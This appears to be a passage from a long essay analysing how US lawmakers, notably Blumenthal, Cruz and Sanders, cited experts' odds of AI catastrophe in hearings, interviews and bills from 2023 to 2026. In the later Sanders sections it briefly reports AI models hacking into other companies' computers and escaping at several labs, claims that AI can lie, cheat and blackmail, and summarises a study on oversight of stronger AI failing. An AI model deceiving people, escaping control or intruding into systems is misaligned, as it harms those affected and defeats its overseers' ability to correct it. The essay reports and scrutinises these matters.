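Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk." Altman thought it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but said they should also discuss how to deal with more capable systems.

### July 2023: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

Blumenthal talked about extinction more directly at the July hearing, where the witnesses were Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Since the May hearing, Altman had joined the hundreds of scientists and executives who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Blumenthal said that "many more than just the three of you" had raised an existential threat (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He described an AI that might make a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply on its own. He still mentioned jobs as potentially one of the worst nightmares.

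Blumenthal again quoted other people, this time from Russell's written testimony, which recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine" in 1933. Blumenthal used this as an example of experts underestimating what people can invent. It is a fair warning against dismissing superintelligence, but also a reason to be careful with any confident expert, including those who say a catastrophe is likely.

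Blumenthal was less accurate when he summarised the witnesses' own views. He said he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away and was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei answered that models able to help with biological weapons were likely in two to three years, and that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said he agreed about the timeline, but then contradicted Blumenthal by saying that it could be a few years or "a couple of decades". Bengio had himself misquoted Altman that afternoon, telling the senators that Altman had said the technology "could go terribly wrong". Altman had said "quite wrong".

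None of the witnesses gave a probability of catastrophe, and no senator asked for one. Bengio had given an interviewer his estimate of about 20 percent earlier that month, so a senator could have asked him to explain it. Amodei gave his estimate of 10 to 25 percent later in the year.

Bengio testified that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of a hundred". A reduction of that size would lower his 20 percent estimate to 0.2 percent. This is only an illustration, because the 20 percent also covered harm by people using AI, and he warned that rules would do less to stop bad actors who ignore them.

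The factor of a hundred is more useful to a legislator than the 20 percent because it is an estimate of what a law would achieve. But Bengio called it "my calculations" and did not explain them, and Blumenthal did not ask about them before thanking him and turning to Russell. The estimate seems optimistic. Christiano guessed that year that realistic efforts to prevent an AI takeover would reduce its probability from about 50 percent to 15, a factor of a little over three.

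Russell compared AI with nuclear power. He recalled that regulators once required designers to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard later rose to once in a million years and then once in 10 million. The low end of Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 estimate, about 0.35 percent a year, is 35,000 times the last of these limits. A core accident is far less serious than extinction, so a regulator might want an even stricter limit for AI.

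Senators could have used this comparison to ask the witnesses how safe an AI system should have to be before release, and how anyone could show that it met that standard. Russell had partly answered the second question by saying that the science of AI was still in its infancy. Instead, Blumenthal handed over to Hawley, who asked where companies make their chips.

### Hearings and a roundtable since 2023

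Congress has held many AI hearings since then, but it does not index them by the probabilities that members mention. A senator or representative may well have read out a p(doom) at one of them, but no such exchange has become well known. Bernie Sanders asked experts about Hinton's figure, as a Pekingnology transcript shows, but at an event he had organised himself.

Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, observed that the discussion had moved from reining in AI to building it. He contrasted Altman's new position with Altman's 2023 request for an agency that could license powerful models. Wildeford could make this comparison because Altman had given Kennedy a specific answer. Altman's answer to Blumenthal about his worst fears was so vague that almost no later statement could contradict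 it.

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. The chair said that the country faced "a similar moment" to the Cold War and that AI presented "both immense promise and real risk" (U.S. Congress, 2025). In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz complained that most of the talk was about beating China but thought some of the questions were excellent. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system that the whole world would then have to contend with. She asked only whether this was possible, so a witness could say yes without suggesting that it was likely.

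On April 16, 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met executives, academics and policy analysts for a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office, members worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-generated pornography, and the technology's use in the war with Iran. Several also brought up Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the company had given only to selected customers because it could break into computer systems.

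Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed, "in any way", that in the AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research.

Crane had asked whether destruction was possible, to which anyone who put the odds at even 1 percent should have said yes. Atkinson instead said that he did not expect it, which someone who put the odds at 20 percent could also say. Atkinson's support for safety research suggests that he did not consider the risk to be zero, and a follow-up question about the odds would have been useful.

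The Democrats were worried too, mainly about how Congress and the public would respond to AI. Min, of California, feared "a revolution on our hands" if politicians ignored the effects of AI on their constituents. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to act in time and imagined that ten years later "the house is on fire." Min and Frost, like Crane, gave their own views instead of quoting an expert, but none of the three gave a probability.

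Witnesses have been more willing to give numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group, testified on September 30, 2026, to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley now chaired. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He considers this a route to superintelligence, but his estimate is for the automation alone, not for a disaster.

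New York's city council came closer to getting an answer about the danger itself at its October 5 hearing. Former AI insiders told the council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control, meaning a probability above 50 percent, according to Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was. Their failure to answer is now on the record, and a member who had only read out someone else's estimate might not have learned as much.

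### The bills that followed

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023, between the two hearings. Section 230 protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the bill would have denied that protection to companies whose generative AI caused harm. Hawley had asked the witnesses in May, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" The right to sue may make companies more careful, but, like the Federal Trade Commission's penalties, it does little to deter them from risking extinction. Hawley tried to pass the bill without a full vote that December, but Ted Cruz objected.

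The two senators also published an outline in September 2023 for a law that would create an independent body to license developers of advanced AI, much as Altman and Marcus had recommended in May. That October, Kennedy, who had asked the witnesses to assume that AI could kill everyone, joined the Democrat Brian Schatz in sponsoring a bill to require labels on AI-generated content. The bill was closer to Montgomery's call for transparency than to the scenario Kennedy had described.

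In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release. Developers who refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would collect data on the likelihood that a given system would cause serious incidents, including a loss of control. This data could give members of Congress better estimates to quote than the guesses of chief executives, though only for the systems tested and the failures that the tests can detect.

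## Elon Musk's 10 to 20 percent, retold by Ted Cruz

On his podcast in March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked Elon Musk for the odds of an AI catastrophe, and Musk said 10 to 20 percent. No senator had asked Sam Altman or Dario Amodei that question at the 2023 hearings. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the main authority over AI legislation and oversees the agency that houses the government's AI testers. Eighteen months after the podcast, he repeated Musk's figure on daytime television when a host asked what Congress was going to do about AI.

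### Musk's position in the government

At the time of the podcast, Musk was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's drive to cut federal spending. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, lists his title as "White House Senior Adviser". Legally he was a special government employee, a category for people expected to work for the government no more than 130 days a year. A White House official told a federal court that February that Musk could advise the president but had no authority to make government decisions himself. He left at the end of May.

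As a special government employee, Musk could keep his outside jobs, and he still ran xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Conflict-of-interest law restricted his official work on matters that would affect his companies financially, but it did not stop him from talking about AI on a podcast. AI risk was not part of his government job. The layoffs that threatened the US AI Safety Institute that February were part of the workforce cuts he was championing.

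Musk was stating his own odds from inside the government, as Lina Khan had done. Khan had legal powers and no stake in the industry. Musk had no formal powers, and people listened to him on AI because of his companies, which also gave him a large stake in the industry.

### The exchange on *Verdict*

TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dates the conversation to "back in January", but details in the episode rule out January of both 2025 and 2026. The hosts discuss the first 50 days of an administration that took office on January 20, and one of them mentions that the actor Gene Hackman, who died in February 2025, "just passed away". They also give Musk's age as 53, and he turned 54 in June 2025. The transcript site The Singju Post gives the premiere as March 17, 2025, as does 600 WREC's *Elon Musk* (2025), a radio station's copy of the show notes.

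Cruz and his co-host, Ben Ferguson, recorded the episode at the White House and spent much of it on government waste. Late in the interview, Cruz asked whether Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, was real, and how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was.

The horror website Creepy Catalog recounts both conversations in *Ted Cruz Went on 'The View' and Said Elon Musk Told Him*, and quotes Musk as answering "20% likely", then "maybe 10%". The Singju Post's transcript omits the 20%, leaving "Likely, maybe 10%", which sounds like a different claim. Musk's next remark confirms the 10 to 20 percent range, since he described the glass as "80 to 90% full" and put the chance of "extreme prosperity for all" at about 80 percent. The transcript gives the time frame as ten years, while TMZ and Creepy Catalog give five to ten.

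Cruz replied that the United States was in a race with China, and that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese." The *Ted Cruz* page of PolitiQuote, an index of politicians' remarks on video, attributes the line to Cruz, but Creepy Catalog seems to attribute it to Musk.

### What the number covered

Musk was asked only about extinction from an attack by robots, and he put the risk at 10 to 20 percent over about ten years. Geoffrey Hinton gave the same range over 30 years, so Musk's estimate implies roughly three times the yearly risk. Axios hid this difference by listing both figures without dates on the day Cruz repeated Musk's.

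Musk had given this range before. In March 2024 he told a conference in California that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent, so his estimate is not wholly independent of Hinton's. That October he told investors in Riyadh that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI going bad, a vaguer outcome. In February 2025, on Joe Rogan's podcast, he put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent and the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent.

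The consistency means less than it seems to, because Musk often uses 80 and 20. On *Verdict* he also said that the government's losses were 80 percent waste and 20 percent fraud, and, a few minutes later, that the cause was 80 percent incompetence and 20 percent malice. He halved his estimate of extinction from one phrase to the next. His other forecasts from that interview don't inspire confidence either. He was "reasonably confident" of saving the government a trillion dollars in the 2026 fiscal year, but federal spending kept rising.

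Calling the glass 80 to 90 percent full makes a gamble sound like good news. If the only possible outcomes are prosperity and extinction, a 20 percent risk of extinction is worth taking only if the gain from prosperity, compared with life as it is, is at least a quarter as large as the loss from extinction. At 10 percent, the gain has to be at least a ninth as large. Some people would accept those terms, but the choice is rarely between this gamble and nothing, since a slower and more careful route might bring most of the prosperity at a lower risk.

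Cruz responded by pointing to China. His remark assumes that the robots are coming whatever America does, so American restraint would achieve nothing. If there were only an even chance that China would build the same thing, American restraint could cut Musk's 20 percent to about 10. Musk gave Cruz some reason to doubt the assumption minutes later, when he said that America was likely to win the race and that Taiwan made all of the most advanced AI chips. A machine that killed everyone would also kill Americans, whichever country built it. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, made the same point when he described Cruz's thinking to the Houston Chronicle, saying "we're in the same boat" if either country's AI led to catastrophe.

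### Little reaction in 2025

Elon Musk, then a presidential adviser, told Senator Ted Cruz in the White House that there was up to a 20 percent chance of robots annihilating humanity within a decade. Hardly anyone treated this as news. 700WLW's *Elon Musk Talks Cutting Government Waste With Ted Cruz On 'Verdict' Podcast* (2025) led with government waste, and the White House does not seem to have endorsed or disowned the figure. Musk's critics had more immediate complaints, because DOGE was closing agencies and firing civil servants that month.

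The figure came up again a few times that year. The political journalist Mark Halperin asked Cruz about his reaction to Musk's odds that spring, on the first episode of Halperin's podcast. In May, Fox Business mentioned the exchange near the end of an article on China. The most critical account was a Chronicle article, which GovTech republished as *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*. It treated the killer-robots joke as typical of Cruz's opposition to safeguards and presented him as having judged the risk worth taking to beat China. That last claim goes slightly beyond what he said, though it is a fair inference.

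### The same number on *The View*

On September 9, 2026, Cruz went on *The View*, an ABC talk show, to promote his book about Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The co-host Alyssa Farah Griffin pressed Cruz on what the Senate would do. Cruz called the warning "highly disturbing" and told the story of Musk's 10 to 20 percent odds.

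| | *Verdict*, March 2025 | *The View*, as TMZ and Creepy Catalog reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "killer robots annihilating humanity" | AI wiping out humanity |
| Odds | 20 percent, "maybe 10%" | 10 to 20 percent |
| Other side of the odds | about 80 percent chance of "extreme prosperity for all" | not reported |
| Cruz's response | prefers American killer robots to Chinese ones | "Holy crap" |

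Cruz got the number right, and widening "killer robots" to AI in general did little to distort Musk's claim. The tone changed more. In 2025 Musk had softened his odds with the promise of prosperity and Cruz had followed with a joke, but in 2026 the same odds came across as shocking.

Cruz may have misremembered the "Holy crap." The phrase appears once in the Singju Post's transcript, in the opening minute, when a host marvels at how much Musk has done in 50 days. After Musk gives the odds, the hosts respond, "So soon? You see a world where that's possible?" The transcript is unreliable at that point, so Cruz could have said it there too. Either way, he was surprised, but he soon changed the subject to China.

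His story also did not answer Farah Griffin's question about what the Senate would do, since the odds are at most a reason to do something.

The entertainment press emphasized different parts of the visit. TMZ led with the odds, followed by three exclamation marks. Ortiz (2026), in *'The View' Hosts Groan at Ted Cruz Giving Trump an A*, reported on the grade Cruz gave the president for the economy. Rawden (2026), in *It Seemed Like Ted Cruz Joined The View As Part Of FCC*, mentioned ABC's dispute with the broadcasting regulator but did not think it was the most interesting part of the visit. Panreck (2026) covered the argument over Thomas for Fox News in *Ted Cruz battles 'The View' on Clarence Thomas and affirmative action*.

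In Benin, Guénet (2026) wrote in *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire* that Cruz had "revealed" Musk's estimate, but Musk had repeatedly given it in public for two and a half years, including on a podcast. Cruz's phrase "he told me" made the estimate sound private.

Political reporters mostly passed over the remark and were more interested in the bill that Cruz was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Two days after the remark, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) covered the reactions of about a dozen members of Congress without mentioning it.

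### Cruz on AI rules, 2023 to 2026

Cruz had spent three years arguing that government was the bigger danger to AI. In a 2023 interview, summarized in the law firm Akin's *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI*, he warned against "heavy-handed" regulation and against requiring developers to get approval in advance. He accepted that AI carried risks but thought Congress did not understand them well enough to judge.

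In 2024 Cruz opposed a bill by Thune that would have had federal scientists watch for dangerous AI and let the Commerce Department enforce the rules. Klobuchar was its main Democratic sponsor. The Chronicle reported that at a hearing Cruz blamed such bills on alarm spread by "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies", a description that fits Musk well.

Cruz kept pushing for light AI regulation after hearing Musk's odds in March 2025. In May he held a hearing with Altman and other executives and promised an approach that was "intentionally and decisively light touch", as IAPP reported. Afterwards he used the word "catastrophic" to describe China winning the AI race (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). In June he tried to use the president's tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI, by tying the ban to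 federal broadband money. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Josh Hawley and three other Republican senators as the ban's fiercest opponents, and the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

That September he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers test products under relaxed federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* described his wider plan as light-touch while "protecting against emerging risks". Lawfare, a law and national security site, summed up the plan's priority as deregulation. The next week he spoke at the Axios summit where Amodei gave his 25 percent. The committee's *We Must Do Both* summarized his message there and at a Politico event as accelerating AI while managing its risks, though he also said that AI was coming "whether you like it or not" and that the question was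 which nation would win. He was still making the argument about competition with China in June 2026, when Townhall quoted him on the values that the winner would build into AI.

The week he appeared on *The View*, Cruz wrote on X that he had joined Klobuchar and Thune in preparing a bill on "catastrophic risks" from biological or nuclear threats, as quoted by Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. He had opposed a bill by the same two senators in 2024, and sixteen months before the post he had described the catastrophe as China winning.

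### Whether the number changed his mind

The timing is strong evidence that Musk's figure did not change Cruz's position on AI rules, at least by itself. Cruz heard the figure in March 2025, discussed it again that spring, and then made his most ambitious attempt to block AI rules. The new development in September 2026 was Coxon's resignation, which had members of both parties demanding action two months before an election. The majority leader had also wanted some form of AI oversight for years, and OpenAI was publicly asking Congress for national safety rules that week.

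The bill's subject also suggests that Musk's number did not persuade Cruz. Musk's odds were for robots annihilating humanity, which implies a loss of control. Cruz's post was about biological and nuclear threats, where the usual fear is that people will use AI to make weapons. If Musk's number had persuaded him, Cruz would presumably want rules on whether AI systems obey their operators, and he mentioned none.

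The number may still have made Coxon's warning easier for Cruz to take seriously. He remembered it for eighteen months, and he had heard it from a friend and political ally, not from a Democrat or one of the executives he distrusted. Quoting Musk on *The View* also let Cruz show alarm without giving odds of his own or explaining why, after first hearing Musk's, he had tried to stop the states from acting.

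Cruz also kept making his argument about China. In *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, published in a Democratic commentator's newsletter on September 11, Nellis (2026) complained that Cruz had told Politico that week that he would rather the killer robots were American. Nellis thought it might be the craziest thing he had ever heard Cruz say. Cruz had said nearly the same words to Musk in 2025.

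## Bernie Sanders and the 10 to 20 percent figure

Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, put Geoffrey Hinton's odds into a bill, whereas Ted Cruz repeated Elon Musk's when a talk-show host asked him what the Senate would do. Sanders does not seem to have given any odds of his own. He has good reason to leave the estimate to others, since he said in a Senate speech in February 2026 that he had failed physics in college, and told a panel of AI scientists two months later that he has a hard time running his television.

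### From "a real chance" to a number

Sanders held a public discussion with Hinton at Georgetown University in late 2025 and often named him afterwards, at first without citing odds. In a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he described "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace people in controlling the planet. That December he told CNN that Hinton expected AI to be smarter than people soon, and that this made the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world less outrageous, according to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*.

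Sanders used stronger words in his Senate speech, which the Congressional Record printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), and in an opinion article on his website, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. The 10 to 20 percent figure appeared in March, in a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers.

| Occasion | Odds attributed to Hinton | Event | Time span |
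|---|---|---|---|
| Senate speech, February 25, 2026 | "a real chance" | people lose control to AI | none |
| Opinion article | "a real chance" | AI wipes out humanity | none |
| Data center bill, March 25, 2026 | 10 to 20 percent | AI wipes out humanity | none |
| Panel at the Capitol, April 29, 2026 | 10 to 20 percent | AI wipes out humanity | none |

Hinton had given the 10 to 20 percent range for both human extinction, on BBC radio in 2024, and an AI takeover, on CBS in 2025. But people could survive a takeover, and Sanders switched from one event to the other within a month without noting the difference.

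Sanders also left out the 30-year timeframe that Hinton had given on the radio. Hinton is partly to blame, because on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025 he said he often gives 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI will "wipe us out", the same words Sanders quotes, without mentioning a date. But Hinton also said the figure was "just gut", a caveat that Sanders omits.

### Hinton's odds in the text of a bill

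Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on March 25, 2026, after announcing it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He filled the bill's findings, the statements of fact meant to justify the law, with quotations from business leaders and scientists, mostly about jobs. Only Hinton's quotation gives odds of extinction. Sanders quoted Musk on "summoning the demon" and Dario Amodei on "almost unimaginable power", but left out Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent and Amodei's of 25 percent.

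Under the bill, Congress would find that experts "have warned" of catastrophe and that Hinton "stated that he believes" the chance is 10 to 20 percent. Congress would be affirming only that Hinton made this estimate, so a member who thought the figure was a wild guess could still vote for the bill.

The odds justify only some of the bill's demands. The bill would let construction resume only after Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, and make sure that new data centers create union jobs and do not raise electricity bills. A law that removed all risk of extinction would therefore not be enough to end the moratorium. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

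### The April panel

On April 29 Sanders asked four scholars whether Hinton was exaggerating. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) described the event as a panel of about 75 minutes, livestreamed from the Capitol. On his own page for it, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, Sanders wrote that he was bringing the scientists together himself. The Institute for AI International Governance (2026), which one of the speakers heads, called it a "public meeting" that Sanders convened and chaired. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), an AI-written summary, wrongly describes it as a hearing of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, at which members questioned witnesses. Sanders is the committee's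 senior minority member, and its Republican chairman calls its hearings.

The error matters because a committee's majority would normally have invited witnesses too, and some of them might have been sceptics. Sanders is the only senator who speaks in the transcript, Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. All four of his guests were already worried about AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal had initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, said he, Tegmark and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University had supported a statement against building superintelligence.

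Tegmark replied that people like Hinton were "sugarcoating it" and that the risk was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%" if companies went ahead with completely unregulated AI. He was referring to the end of "civilization as we know it", which is broader than extinction. He said he based his estimate on a paper his group had recently published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but he did not name the paper or explain how it led to the estimate.

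His description fits a study of oversight that he and three MIT colleagues presented there in 2025. They treated a weaker AI supervising a stronger one as a contest between rated players, as in chess, and examined four such contests, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker player in chess would expect to win about one game in eleven, oversight succeeded about 52 percent of the time in the debate and 9 to 14 percent in the other three, even with the best chain of supervisors.

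Those results are good evidence that supervising a much more capable AI is difficult. To turn them into a probability that AI ends civilisation, Tegmark also has to estimate how likely companies are to build such a system, whether they would rely on this kind of supervision, and how often a failure would be disastrous. He can't get those numbers from the paper, so his estimate is also largely a judgement.

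Krueger went higher, to more than 50 percent "if we don't do anything". He said Hinton personally believes the risk is nearer 50 percent but gives a lower figure to allow for other experts' views, as Hinton told METR in 2024. Krueger also said surveys show most AI experts putting the chance of extinction, or something equally bad, at 10 percent or more. That somewhat overstates the 2023 survey, in which the share was about half at most, and a widespread belief in a 10 percent risk would not support a figure above 50 percent.

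The gap between Hinton's estimate and those of Tegmark and Krueger may come partly from different assumptions. Tegmark and Krueger were describing a world in which governments do nothing, while Hinton had explained on the podcast that his 10 to 20 percent allowed for human ingenuity and the hope that enough research would solve the problem. Paul Christiano likewise gave a lower estimate with efforts at prevention than without them.

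Zeng agreed with the others but gave no number. He said that nobody has scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough, and that people who misunderstand today's AI could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence. Later he rejected Krueger's comparison with species that humans have driven extinct, arguing that a superintelligence could also be "super altruistic". Sanders asked Xue whether the world had responded effectively, but not about the odds. Xue said the response had been "not enough and not very effective", because the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than government, and the major AI powers are rivals.

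Sanders responded to Krueger's figure with "That is very comforting" and moved on to Xue. He had just heard two estimates well above the one in his bill, and he did not ask either man how he had reached his estimate.

### The pause and the ban

Over the summer Sanders shifted from citing expert odds to citing events that had already happened. In a letter of August 10 that included no probabilities, Sanders (2026) asked Sam Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to pause AI development. He cited an OpenAI model that had hacked into another company's computers, similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to create new viruses. He also quoted each company's promise to stop if its technology outran its safeguards.

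On September 3 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI in the meantime. Neither their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, nor their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives odds. The press release instead cites the incidents and companies' admissions that they do not fully understand their models.

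The two men released the text on September 23. Sanders told reporters that day that he feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Hinton's 10 to 20 percent figure does not refer to either kind of disaster.

The bill's official summary defines superintelligence as either a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported a narrower version of the first test in the bill's text: beating people at most tasks. The difference could decide whether the ban covers products already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president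 said might qualify as artificial general intelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

Roll Call also reported a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, change their own functions or help design weapons. Stan described at least one of these as a warning sign, not grounds for a ban. If deception alone were enough, the ban would cover existing models, since Sanders had told the Senate in February that AI can already lie, cheat and blackmail.

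The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, roughly half of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the press release calls the "corporate death penalty". The bill sets no deadline for the department, so a president could prolong the pause by not hiring anyone or shorten it by hurrying out weak rules.

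Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe, which implies a much higher probability than Hinton's. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but preferred "a more measured approach". The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it. Like the data center bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it.

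Between the announcement and the release of the text, Sanders scheduled a briefing for senators on September 16 with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher who had helped investigate the OpenAI incident. Common Dreams's preview gave Hinton's full figure, a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. It also mentioned Cotra's 2023 estimate of a roughly 50 percent chance that AI would be making most important economic and social decisions by around 2040. A senator could easily misreport Cotra's figure as a 50 percent chance of doom, although such a world might go well or badly.

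### From expert odds to a halt

Sanders argues that leading scientists think AI may wipe out humanity, that society would not tolerate such a risk from any other industry, and that companies must therefore stop. His allies have supplied much of the comparison with other industries.

Critics can object that nobody has measured the odds and that Sanders picks the experts. He did acknowledge some uncertainty in February, when he told the Senate that AI leaders were perhaps wrong "about this or that detail", though he was talking mainly about their predictions for jobs. But he invited no sceptics in April, while Chuck Schumer's forum heard from Andrew Ng, who put the odds of one route to extinction at less than 1 in 10 million over a century. Axios noted that some critics also see talk of doom as advertising for powerful products. That objection applies more to the chief executives than to Hinton,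 who left Google to speak freely.

Sanders could answer the charge that he picked his experts selectively by citing the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of researchers. His argument would hardly suffer, because an airline that expected to lose 5 percent of its flights would not operate. The choice of experts is decisive only if people like Ng are right. Ng's figure works out to less than one in a billion a year, about a hundred times lower than the strictest limit for nuclear reactor accidents that Stuart Russell described to the Senate in 2023. A 5 percent risk and a risk as low as Ng's estimate call for completely different policies, and Sanders has not explained why he believes Hinton over Ng.

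The comparison with other industries is the strongest part of the case. Casar said that letting companies decide how much risk to take "is not how this works in any other industry", and Tegmark told the April panel that the government regulates sandwich shops more strictly than AI. Regulators generally require evidence of safety before a product goes on sale, but they don't usually ban a whole class of products because experts are worried about it. The comparison therefore supports the bill's approval system better than its permanent ban.

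Governments have also knowingly run enormous risks when they thought the alternative was worse. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war with the Soviet Union during the 1962 missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Sanders could reply that hardly anyone considers the crisis a model to follow.

The last step in the argument, from an unacceptable risk to a halt, depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk and what benefits it would delay. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Suppose, unrealistically, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. A one-year pause would then mean 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only people now alive, the pause would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths,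 the threshold would be only 0.075 points. A small reduction in risk could therefore justify a short pause, but whether the pause reduces the risk at all depends on whether researchers use the time to make AI safer.

A permanent ban is harder to defend in this way, because the benefits would be lost rather than delayed. Tegmark thinks narrower, controllable AI could provide most of them, including cures for cancer. The experts Sanders cites also asked for less than he does. In the findings of his March bill, he quoted a call from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. His ban includes no conditions for lifting it, though a later Congress could repeal it.

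### Bessent and the race with China

Sanders's choice of guests in April drew more criticism than his 10 to 20 percent figure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also objected, and a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported Sanders's reply that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, American and Chinese scientists could too.

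That is a good defence of the guest list, but Bessent's point was about who writes the rules. Sanders could have added that the United States had few rules to offer the world, since Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. Bessent did not mention Hinton's figure. If the figure is roughly right, an American standard would have to reduce the risk to protect people.

Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described Sanders as breaking with both parties, which treat AI as a contest between the United States and China. He had told the Senate in February that nobody should want to win a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". His March bill would forbid exporting chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, and his September bill would make a worldwide ban the goal of American diplomacy. But neither bill would delay domestic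 restrictions until other countries agreed, whereas two of the executives Sanders quotes in support, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, said they favoured slowing down if others did too.

At the panel, Sanders recalled that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had cooperated because neither wanted a nuclear war. Tegmark said the same incentive exists with AI, because whichever country builds superintelligence first will lose control of it. Responsible Statecraft summed up the panellists' view of the race as "suicidal".

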